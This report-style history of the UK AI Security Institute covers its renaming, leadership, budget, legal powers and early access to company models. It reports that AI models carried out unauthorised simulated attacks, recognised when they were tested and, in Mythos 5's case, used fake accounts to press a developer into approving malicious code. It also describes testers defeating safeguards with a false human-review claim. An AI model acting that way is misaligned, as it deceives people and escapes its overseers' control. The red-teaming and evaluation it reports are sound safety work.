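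A third view was that the new name changed very little. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wanted the institute to help businesses adopt AI, complained that the rebranding "achieves little" because the institute had always concentrated on extreme risks. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, was friendlier. He said that "the title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on", according to MacKenzie in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*.

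The first and third explanations can both be true. If Kyle wanted to reassure Washington without losing the institute's expertise, he could do so with little disruption by changing the name and disowning a small area of work. This seems to me the most likely account, although the evidence about Kyle's motives is circumstantial.

### The critics' objections

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that studies AI and society, was "deeply concerned" that ministers had dropped bias from the institute's work. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands, and said it was unclear who would now deal with the problem. Kyle, answering Parliament, pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the work on assurance. This only partly met the objection. Both may help organisations that use AI, but Kyle did not say that either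 would test the most advanced models for bias, as the founding document had promised.

Birtwistle also said the government still needed to understand AI's effects on jobs, inequality and the environment, according to UKAuthority. Of these, only jobs were on the institute's agenda, which included threats to the economy from changes in the labour market. In February 2026 the institute published a pilot study of how much AI helps people with common work tasks.

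Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He feared that the government would leave decisions about training data to the large internet platforms. The institute has continued to study training data, but for security reasons. For example, it has studied whether attackers can corrupt the data and whether developers can make a model safer by removing dangerous biological information from it. It has done more work on factual accuracy, which is Full Fact's subject. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims by AI models.

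Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, worried about the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Khlaaf (2025) warned that superficial tests could give AI systems "a clean chit before they are ready" for military use. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships.

Judging by its published results, the institute does not appear to be simply declaring AI models safe. In February 2026 it described an automated way to get past the strongest safeguards on AI models, and in September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. But these results do not address Khlaaf's point about military use, which is not among the six areas of risk in the agenda. The institute also keeps its chemical and biological work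 largely secret, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough it is.

Her concern about independence has become harder to dismiss. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models the institute tests, both help to fund the Alignment Project. Their money supports outside researchers, not the testing teams, and there is no sign that it has bought either company a better result. Still, the institute now relies on both companies for some of the money it gives out in grants, as well as for access to their models.

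## Leaders, money and place in government, 2025 to 2026

The institute's leaders kept their jobs when Kyle renamed it in February 2025, but by November 2026 new people held or were due to take almost every full-time post at the top. By then, Burnham had moved the institute closer to the prime minister. Ministers still had not given it any legal powers.

| Post | February 2025 | Autumn 2025 | June 2026 | End of November 2026 |
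|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Ian Hogarth | Hogarth | Hogarth | Probably Hogarth |
| Director | Ollie Ilott | Adam Beaumont (interim) | Beaumont (interim) | Henry de Zoete |
| Chief technology officer | Jade Leung | Leung | Leung | Successor unclear |
| Chief scientist | Geoffrey Irving | Irving | Irving | Successor unclear |

### An interim director from GCHQ

In August 2025 Ilott moved up one grade, from director of the institute to DSIT's interim director general for AI. According to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, the new job covered both the institute and "AI opportunities". He therefore still oversaw the institute, alongside work that could compete with it for money and ministers' attention.

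Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, took over as interim director that autumn. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that the institute confirmed the appointment about a month after he started, and only after Transformer had asked about it. Transformer expected his arrival to cement the institute's focus on national security. His background supports this, since the UK government's *Interim Director* describes him as a former national security leader who had worked on the response to terrorist incidents.

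But the institute already had a connection to GCHQ, whose director had sat on its advisory board since 2023. The institute's other work continued under Beaumont. *Science* published the study of political persuasion in December 2025, and the institute announced 60 alignment grants two months later.

Beaumont stayed for almost a year. In mid-2026 the government advertised for a director and a chief research officer to be "equal co-leaders" of about 200 staff, according to the Civil Service's *Director AISI*. The director would lead on policy, national security and operations, and the research officer on science and technical work. Applicants for director could either understand AI already or show that they could learn quickly. In *Chief Research Officer*, the Civil Service asked for a significant body of original research on frontier AI.

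### Sunak's former adviser becomes director

The institute named Henry de Zoete as director in August 2026, a month after Burnham became prime minister. Beaumont returned to GCHQ, according to *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (uktech.news, 2026).

Trendall (2026) confirms in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* that De Zoete was Sunak's AI adviser from 2023 to 2024. He had also been a special adviser to Michael Gove, the Conservative education secretary, from 2010 to 2013, and later digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union.

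He held a civil service post under Sunak, so the rule that ends special advisers' appointments did not apply to him. He still left in July 2024, the month Labour took office, according to a University of Oxford biography. He returned under Starmer in March 2026 as DSIT's part-time adviser on AI and investment. DSIT told Trendall that the appointment had followed the recruitment rules, but did not answer when asked whether it had advertised the job. Josh Simons, a Labour MP who had recently been a minister, welcomed the choice.

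Labour governments gave de Zoete two jobs working on AI within six months, which is good evidence that ministers did not treat the institute as a Conservative project. It is weaker evidence of Burnham's own preferences, because filling a senior civil service post usually takes months. If de Zoete was hired through the advertised competition, the competition probably opened while Starmer was still prime minister.

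The institute also named Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer in August. He already worked there, although uktech.news described him as joining. According to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*, he was head of safety in 2023 at the Foundation Model Taskforce, the institute's earlier form. He later became deputy director of the institute's research unit, where he led its technical research and testing teams.

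By the end of November the institute was calling de Zoete and Burnikell its "Directors" on its website. The term may loosely describe its two most senior officials, since Burnikell was still officially chief strategy officer. The government does not seem to have announced a chief research officer, so the plan for an official and a scientist to lead the institute as equals may not yet have taken effect.

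### Leung, Irving and Hogarth

Jade Leung became Starmer's AI adviser in August 2025 while remaining the institute's chief technology officer. This gave the institute a direct connection to the prime minister but took up some of her time. Narayan later credited her with two things that have little to do with testing models: an AI agreement with Ukraine and the creation of AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for new data centres.

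Leung kept both jobs when Burnham arrived. On 23 September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that she would give them up at the end of the month "due to personal circumstances". She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. The Cabinet Office gave no further explanation. A political quarrel seems unlikely, because the same government gave her two new roles and Burnham publicly thanked her.

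Irving, who was chief scientist, has left for family reasons. Hogarth is probably still chair. The AI Security Institute listed him as chair in June 2026, and the government does not appear to have named anyone else since.

Three of the five leaders the institute named on its website in June, Beaumont, Leung and Irving, had given up their full-time jobs there by the end of November, within months of Burnham's arrival. Beaumont's post was temporary, and Irving and Leung gave personal reasons, with Leung keeping a part-time role. The departures therefore don't by themselves show a break under Burnham.

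More seriously, the institute lost its chief technology officer and chief scientist within a few months of each other. Burnikell's experience of running the research unit may have helped to fill the technical gap, but he was a career civil servant, while Irving had led research teams at AI companies.

### What Burnham changed

Burnham seemed unlikely to give AI much attention. His stated priorities were the cost of living, giving more power to the regions and paying for social care (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). Starmer, by contrast, had repeatedly said AI would help bring economic growth.

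On 20 July, his first day in office, Burnham abolished DSIT and added science to the business ministry's responsibilities, according to Jones (2026), in *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*. The new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet included a second Downing Street headquarters in Manchester, called No 10 North. The new structure divided AI policy among three parts of government:

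- The centre of government took the institute, AI strategy and the new AI Taskforce.
- The business ministry took the adoption of AI by companies, and new technologies in general.
- The culture ministry took the Government Digital Service and the incubator that develops AI tools for public services.

Ball doubted that Narayan, the AI minister, would oversee much of this from day to day. A consultant who works with the government told Ball he expected to get nothing done before September or October, while officials found out who they worked for. Rachel Coldicutt, another technology consultant, said people in the field would have to deal with three times as many officials as before.

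The institute appears to have avoided the worst of this disruption. It published its joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July and its findings on GPT-6 Astra in September. Those reports drew on work by existing teams, so they are weak evidence about slower effects, such as delays in hiring or approving contracts.

The AI Taskforce has a different purpose from the institute. The Cabinet Office expected it to pursue AI's benefits for growth, prosperity and public services. Ilott became head of the taskforce in August, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). He had been responsible for the institute at DSIT, but it is unclear whether de Zoete now reports to him.

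Working close to the AI Taskforce could help the institute's findings reach the people who write the government's strategy. It could also make unwelcome findings harder to publish, because officials in the same organisation are trying to persuade the public and investors of AI's benefits. Leung sees both sides through her two part-time roles.

Ilott, Leung, de Zoete and Burnikell had all worked on AI safety for Sunak's government in 2023. Three years and two prime ministers later, two of them ran the institute, one ran the AI Taskforce and the fourth advised both bodies. This continuity gave the institute experienced allies near the prime minister, but it also meant that few of the officials best placed to question its approach were new to it.

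### The letter of 29 November 2026

Burnham received a letter from de Zoete and Burnikell on Sunday 29 November. The next day he read two passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and published the whole letter that afternoon.

The four-page letter is mainly about AI companies using AI to develop their next models. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that there was evidence this was already speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. According to the transcript published by Byrne (2026) in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, they concluded that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control it, with potentially serious harm, though they said this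 was just as uncertain.

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, explains the reasoning. AI agents already write code, repair research systems and run experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas, although people still set priorities and judge the results. If better AI does more of the research that produces better AI, each improvement can speed up the next. Dangerous abilities in cyber attacks or biology could then arrive before anyone had measured them or developed safeguards. The institute also pointed out that progress could slow for other reasons.

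ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the letter, summarises its evidence under several themes:

- AI agents were doing a fast-growing share of the research at OpenAI and Anthropic.
- People at Anthropic could review only a tiny fraction of the agent activity that its automated monitoring had flagged.
- A leading model usually recognised when the institute was testing it, so its behaviour in tests might not match its behaviour in ordinary use.
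- AI systems assigned to monitor other AI systems missed some known violations.
- Companies were using their strongest models internally for months before any outside body could test them.

The last point matters most for the institute's own work, because testing a model shortly before its release does little to address risks that arise while the company is already using it to build the next one.

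De Zoete and Burnikell also covered cyber attacks. The institute first found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, according to Woollacott's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026). By February 2026, with newer models, it was doubling in under five months, and the strongest models since then had improved faster still. The institute added that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

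The letter was probably part of a planned announcement. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter was dated, and his office had a detailed response ready by Monday afternoon. He told the committee that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking. The planning does not make the findings less reliable. Officials who wanted only to support a speech would have had little reason to stress their uncertainty so often. But the letter is not an example of the institute publicly challenging a reluctant government.

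The institute's advice to the prime minister is evidence about its mandate. The advice was now mainly about loss of human control, which the press release for the 2025 renaming had left out. Burnham called the institute a "global asset" and credited Sunak with creating it.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out four aims for an international agreement that Burnham hoped to reach while Britain chaired the G20 group of large economies in 2027. People should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, who Burnham told MPs might work inside the companies, should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve the public good and be kept from people who would misuse it.

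Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair, and gave the institute the added tasks of publishing details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offering its expertise to other countries. Writing standards for discussion takes the institute further from pure testing and research, though it does not make it a regulator, which the 2023 document ruled out. The extra work could also stretch the staff. Two weeks earlier, Cavanaugh and Camilleri had warned the institute against overloading its technical specialists, whom they called its "most critical asset".

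### What the institute costs

The institute says it receives £66 million per financial year. Ministers have announced several larger sums that include its funding, but those sums cover longer periods or also pay for other work.

| Money | Amount | Period | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute's stated funding | £66 million | Each financial year | The institute; unclear whether this includes grants |
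| The institute's stated grant funding | More than £15 million | Not stated | Outside researchers |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Total by February 2026 | Outside researchers; includes money from companies and other partners |
| 2025 Spending Review | £200 million | Several years | AI testing and cyber defence; division unclear |
| Latest Budget | £500 million | Not stated | AI testing, cyber defence, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils |

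The two grant figures should not be added together, because the institute may be counting some of the same money in both.

The 2025 Spending Review set ministries' day-to-day budgets for three years, from April 2026. Three years at £66 million comes to £198 million, so the £200 million that the Prime Minister's Office mentioned may be mostly the institute's own budget. But the match could be a coincidence, because the press release described the £200 million as earlier support for the same mix of AI testing and cyber defence as the £500 million.

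Readers can infer little about the institute's future budget from the £500 million. If the institute received a tenth of the money over three years, its funding would rise by about £17 million a year, or a quarter. If nearly all the money went to protecting hospitals and councils, its funding might barely change.

Staff costs probably account for only about a third of the £66 million. A technical specialist on £110,000 costs roughly £145,000 a year with pension contributions and employer's tax. If the institute has 100 such specialists, and its other 100 staff cost about £85,000 each, the total is £23 million. This is a rough estimate, but it leaves more than £40 million for computing, contractors, other running costs and perhaps grants. The institute could absorb a modest cut for a while without dismissing researchers, though they would have less computing power.

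Inflation could also cut the budget in real terms without any announcement. If prices rose by 3% a year and the budget stayed at £66 million, the institute would lose about £2 million of purchasing power in the first year, roughly the cost of 14 specialists. The £66 million was also a DSIT figure, and the Cabinet Office's July fact sheet on the reorganisation did not include the sum the Cabinet Office would inherit.

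Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued that the institute should avoid becoming a research funder and focus on work that only it can do. Before their article appeared, the institute had already decided not to plan a second round of the Alignment Project in 2026, which is consistent with their advice.

### Ministers' answers on legal powers

Kyle's promise to put the institute on a statutory footing had weakened by the summer of 2025. When an MP asked about it that July, Feryal Clark, a junior minister, neither confirmed nor withdrew it. Her answer, recorded by UK Parliament, cited the government's general preference for existing regulators.

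Baroness Lloyd, who answered for DSIT in the House of Lords, took much the same position in October 2025 when asked whether the institute's advisory role would grow to include binding regulatory functions. According to UK Parliament, she acknowledged that the most advanced systems posed distinct risks and described the institute's research on them. She repeated that existing regulators should oversee most AI, and promised only that Britain would be prepared for change.

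Both answers avoided the main issue. Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies that make the most powerful models, which are the ones the institute tests. A policy for "most AI systems" leaves open what should happen to the exceptions.

Ministers have not introduced the AI bill that Kyle described. The nearest substitute is the clause on inspecting AI companies that Smith reported in October. It belongs to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament at the end of November 2026. The Prime Minister's Office summarised the bill on 30 November, covering tougher security rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers, and a duty to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It did not mention the clause, but a short press release can easily leave one out, so this does not show that ministers had dropped the idea.

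Burnham's response to the letter also relied on cooperation. He asked AI companies to be open about risks and offered them the institute's help with independent testing, but announced no law requiring them to accept it. Yet de Zoete and Burnikell were worried about what companies do with their models long before release, when they have the least commercial reason to give outsiders access. Independent checks at that stage would be hard to guarantee without a legal power to require them.

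## Access to company models, from Bletchley to the White House request of 2026

AI companies have let the institute test unreleased models under Sunak, Starmer and Burnham. No change of British government seems to have interrupted this access. The one known interruption, in September 2026, began with a White House request.

### What a company provides and what it gets back

The institute's researchers connect to the company's own machines, so the company decides which version of a model they see, for how long and with which safeguards. It can also end a test by closing the researchers' account.

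Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the most detailed public account of what testers receive. The company gave the British and American institutes:

- early versions of its safeguards, before they went live
- models with full safeguards, with some and with none
- documents on how the safeguards worked, their known weaknesses and which requests the models should refuse
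- live scores from its classifiers, the programs that watch for attempts at misuse

The unprotected models let testers see how much help a criminal could get by defeating the safeguards. If testers ask a protected model for help with a weapon and it refuses, they may learn only that the safeguards held. The live scores let testers see how close an attack came to working, so that they can improve the attack.

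In return, the company learns where its defences fail. Testers got past early classifiers by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the request. They also developed a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many harmful requests, and Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response. The institutes tested several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and at critical times they were in touch with the company every day.

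Anthropic had reason to present the partnership favourably, but it also listed ways its own safeguards had failed, which makes its account more believable. The account credits the two institutes jointly, so readers cannot tell which findings were British. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing DSIT's annual report, write that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release.

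Anthropic mentions an agreement with each institute, but neither side appears to have published the British one, so its confidentiality terms can only be inferred from how the institute behaves. In two joint tests with the American institute in late 2024, the testers gave the developer their findings before the model's release and published a summary two to four weeks after it. The British institute left its biology findings out of both summaries, although the Americans published theirs. It may have done so more to prevent misuse of the information than to protect the companies.

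Either side can stop, because the work is voluntary. The institute can decline to test a model, for instance because it is short of staff. A company that skips the test loses some useful advice and public credit, but it can still launch the model on schedule.

### One test in detail: Zero Energy, November 2026

This access allowed the institute to test OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that an AI agent tries to break into. The institute's earlier ranges contained a deliberate weakness for the model to find. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these earlier ranges, which simulated an attack on a small, poorly defended company, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

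The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no planted weakness. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that advises the public on cyber attacks, reviewed the design.

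OpenAI gave the institute a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which researchers tested from 10 to 13 November with its cyber safeguards switched off. They also ran two of the company's earlier models.

| Model | Result | Median time to break in | Median cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
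| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None | None |

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve runs with a median of 15 hours would not fit into four days one after another, so the institute must have run several at once. If the medians are close to the averages, all 23 successful runs cost about $7,000 in model use. Paying for model use was therefore a small obstacle compared with five months of building and the need for OpenAI's permission.

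OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra within about a week of the test. The company rated the model's cyber abilities "Critical", the highest level on its own scale, and the institute said that its results supported this rating. This gave outsiders an independent check on the company's claim, but the institute did not publish until 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. Four days of testing shortly before a launch also leave a company little time to fix a serious problem.

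The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the public version of the model has its safeguards on, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do with it.

### From the Bletchley promise to the first joint tests

Access to company models goes back to the Bletchley summit of November 2023. According to the AI Safety Institute, 11 countries and the leading companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed there to work together on safety testing. The agreement was a political statement and set no penalty for companies that ignored it.

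Companies were slow to give the institute access to their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without giving the institute early access, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a good idea but very hard to put into practice.

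In May, Hogarth wrote more warmly that the institute had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. By then the chancellor had announced in the spring Budget that the institute had tested one model before release. Both accounts could be true if most companies were still working out how to cooperate. Hogarth also needed the companies' help, so he had good reason to be polite about them.

In the next known test, Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, two weeks before the general election that changed the government. The institute shared its results with its American counterpart, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model*.

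A critic complained in a forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, that this access was probably very shallow. Anthropic had not mentioned anything deeper, and it had described its techniques for getting past the model's refusals as internal. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn safety filters down or off. The critic was guessing from what Anthropic left out and may have been wrong. But testers who have little time and must work with a model's safeguards on can easily miss abilities that users later discover. By September 2025, when Anthropic described giving testers models without safeguards, the complaint mostly no longer applied.

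The institute continued to have access to company models under Labour. With its American counterpart, it tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and OpenAI's o1 before its release that December. Anthropic confirmed the testing of its model in *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*. OpenAI did the same in its safety report on o1, but did not include the results.

The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* give both countries' results. The British scores below show the share of tasks each model completed, next to the best score by any older model in the same test.

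| British test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best older model in that test | o1 | Best older model in that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The cyber tasks came from a set of 47, of which the institute had kept 32 private. Private tasks give a fairer test, because a model may have seen the answers to public ones during training. The Americans ran their own set of 40 public cyber tasks, on which the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32.5% and o1 scored 45%. The institute also found that it could routinely get past the safeguards on the version of Sonnet it tested.

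NIST warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. It also said that the tested version of o1 had trouble using software tools, and that a better version might have scored higher. A drawback of access before release is that the company may still be changing the model.

The earlier Sonnet test had included all four of the older models in the o1 test, and none scored above 36% on apprentice-level cyber tasks. About two months later, in the o1 test, one of them scored 46% on what appears to be the same set of tasks, a rise of at least ten percentage points, although the model was supposedly the same. The most likely reason is that the institute had found better ways to run it. If so, a short period of access can make a model look less capable than it is, because testers need time to learn how to get the best from it.

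The known tests before release show no gap at either the election or the change of name:

| Model | Company | Release | Prime minister at release | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | Sunak | That the test took place |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | October 2024 | Starmer | Most results |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | Starmer | Most results |
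| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Anthropic | 2025 | Starmer | Examples of weaknesses in safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | Burnham | Results on unauthorised attacks |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | Burnham | Results on Zero Energy |

The list is certainly incomplete, because it omits tests that nobody has described publicly. It shows that companies offered some models, but not how many they withheld.

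### The agreements of 2025

In 2025 the government signed memorandums of understanding with three AI companies. The memorandums mostly cover the use of AI in Britain, but each also mentions the institute's work.

| Company and date | Who made the agreement | Main subject | Role of the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | DSIT and Anthropic | AI in public services and the economy | Continued joint work on capabilities and security risks |
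| OpenAI, July 2025 | Peter Kyle and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | AI in public services, and investment in data centres | Sharing of technical information |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | DSIT and Google DeepMind | AI for science, education and public services | Continued work on safety |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | The institute and Google DeepMind | Joint safety research | A party to the agreement |

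Only the last of these, the memorandum with Google DeepMind, is mainly about the institute. AISI calls it "a new research MOU" that expands an existing partnership. The company shares models, data and ideas for joint projects, including research on whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning. This goes further than testing finished models, but it does not oblige the company to submit each new model.

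All three companies had let the institute test models before the first memorandum existed, so the memorandums did not create its access. The testing arrangements seem to be in separate documents, such as the agreement with the institute that Anthropic mentions in its 2025 account.

Broad agreements of this kind can help the institute, because a company that hopes to sell to the British government has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the government's testers. They can also hinder it, because ministers who want the same company to build data centres may not welcome a damaging test result, though there is no public sign that they have suppressed one. None of the agreements would have prevented the events of September 2026.

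### The interruption of September 2026

American restrictions on access had begun in June, when the US government barred foreign users from two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The US commerce department feared that users could get round the models' safeguards. The government later lifted the ban, but AI companies now knew it was willing to cut off users abroad.

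Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with looser safeguards than usual for approved users in cyber security and the life sciences, on 1 September. It offered the model only to American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had not submitted the model to the institute, although American testers had received it. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes this as the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute.

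The Cabinet Office did not answer the point directly. It said the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". OpenAI was still cooperating, and the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

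A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official added that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, links the request to worries about cyber security after a series of incidents. The security argument has some merit, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws may find them in American government systems, and officials may want to repair these before anyone else has the model. It is unclear from this argument why a close intelligence ally had to wait when other American organisations did not.

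In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) connects the request to three models the companies had launched on 22 September. The models were already public when Politico published its story, so the institute could no longer test them before release.

| Model | Launch | Access for the institute before launch | Company's public response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September | None | Said it was working with the US government to widen access |
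| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September | Yes | None needed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 22 September | Reportedly none | Declined to comment |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 22 September | Reportedly none | Declined to comment |

The evidence that Anthropic complied is fairly strong. Politico reported that the company appeared to have agreed, and de Zoete acknowledged that the institute lacked access to its model. OpenAI's response is less clear, because nobody seems to have confirmed publicly that it held back GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna because of the request.

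Google DeepMind's position is also uncertain. Politico's story named only OpenAI and Anthropic. But *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), which summarises a Telegraph report, includes Google DeepMind among the companies whose models the institute could test again.

### Whether Mythos 5.1 was part of the same dispute

Butcher writes that the White House's instruction led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. This may be right, but the order of events does not prove it. Anthropic restricted the model more than three weeks before the request was first reported, and the date of the request itself is not public.

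The American official's remark that this "has been our policy" suggests that the request, or something like it, was older than the news story. So does Anthropic's statement on 1 September that it was coordinating with the US government. But the institute tested GPT-6 Astra the same week. A rule covering every new model should have prevented that, unless American agencies had already finished their review. Anthropic may have limited Mythos 5.1 to American users on its own after its experience in June. American policy probably caused both cases, but they may not have resulted from one decision.

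Reporters also disagree about how forceful the White House was. Politico described a request, while Butcher wrote that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop. The difference may have mattered little to Anthropic, which had recently been under an export ban and could expect trouble from the same government if it refused even a request.

### The reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had changed its mind. American developers could again give Britain early access without falling out with the White House, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), another Reuters story in The Straits Times. Butcher credits private lobbying by Narayan. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented, so the Telegraph's report was at first the only public evidence of the reversal.

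Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, so the interruption itself could have been longer. For Mythos 5.1, 40 days passed between the launch and the reported reversal.

The institute kept publishing in the meantime. On 28 September it released *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), based on tests from before the model's launch. Other AI models simulated the whole scenario in those tests, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did could affect a real system. A short loss of access may not show in an institute's publications while it still has earlier results to write up. After several months without new models, the institute would have had much less to publish about the most advanced systems.

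September still counts as a brief break in access, because a leading developer had withheld a model before release. If Butcher is right about the lobbying, having a minister responsible for AI who attended Cabinet may have helped end the break.

### Testing since October

The test of GPT-6.2 Astra is the best evidence that access returned. OpenAI gave the institute the unreleased model, with its cyber safeguards off, 30 days after the reported reversal.

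The evidence that Anthropic has resumed early access is weaker. In late October, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) described findings by the company and the institute on Mythos 5 and newer models. But the institute could have tested the newer models after their release, so these findings do not show that early access has resumed.

They do show that the institute and a company can disagree in public. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagreed about why the newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the models may have recognised that they were being tested. The second possibility is more worrying, and de Zoete and Burnikell raised the same problem in their November letter to Burnham.

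The same findings point to a risk in testing itself. During one of the institute's tests, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Before handing over a model without safeguards, a company or an American official could reasonably ask how the institute would prevent a repeat. Full simulation, as in the GPT-6 Astra test, is one answer, although a model may more easily recognise a simulated world as a test.

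The published results from Zero Energy cover only OpenAI's models so far. AISI expects to test models from other companies in the future.

### The case for a legal power

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute can no longer take its early access for granted, because it depends on companies' goodwill and cannot compel them. The events of September support their argument, since Anthropic broke no law by withholding Mythos 5.1 and did not have to give Britain a reason. Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) described the institute in October as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder.

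Voluntary access may also fail when it matters most, because a company has more to lose from an independent test of a dangerous model than of a harmless one, and a foreign government has more reason to object to the test. Mythos 5.1 was a powerful model with looser safeguards, the kind that a government would want to examine.

An institute that depends on companies' goodwill for access may also be tempted to soften or delay its findings. The published evidence does not suggest that the institute has done this, given how critical it has been of models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, but outsiders cannot see any findings it leaves out. A legal right to test models would remove the temptation to protect access in this way.

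A law could also be fairer to companies. At present, a company that cooperates spends staff time on the tests and risks bad publicity, while a competitor can avoid both by refusing. Requiring every developer of the most powerful models to allow testing would end that advantage.

### Why a law might not secure access

The main difficulty is that most of the leading companies are American. A British law could reach their offices, staff and sales in Britain, but it could not easily make a company in San Francisco hand over an unreleased model on computers in the United States. Much would depend on what triggered the duty:

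- If companies had to submit a model before selling it in Britain, the law would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered it only to American organisations. A company could also avoid the test by launching in Britain later than elsewhere.
- If the duty applied to any developer with operations in Britain, it could cover unreleased models too. It would have most force over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. But it would give American companies a reason to keep their British offices small.

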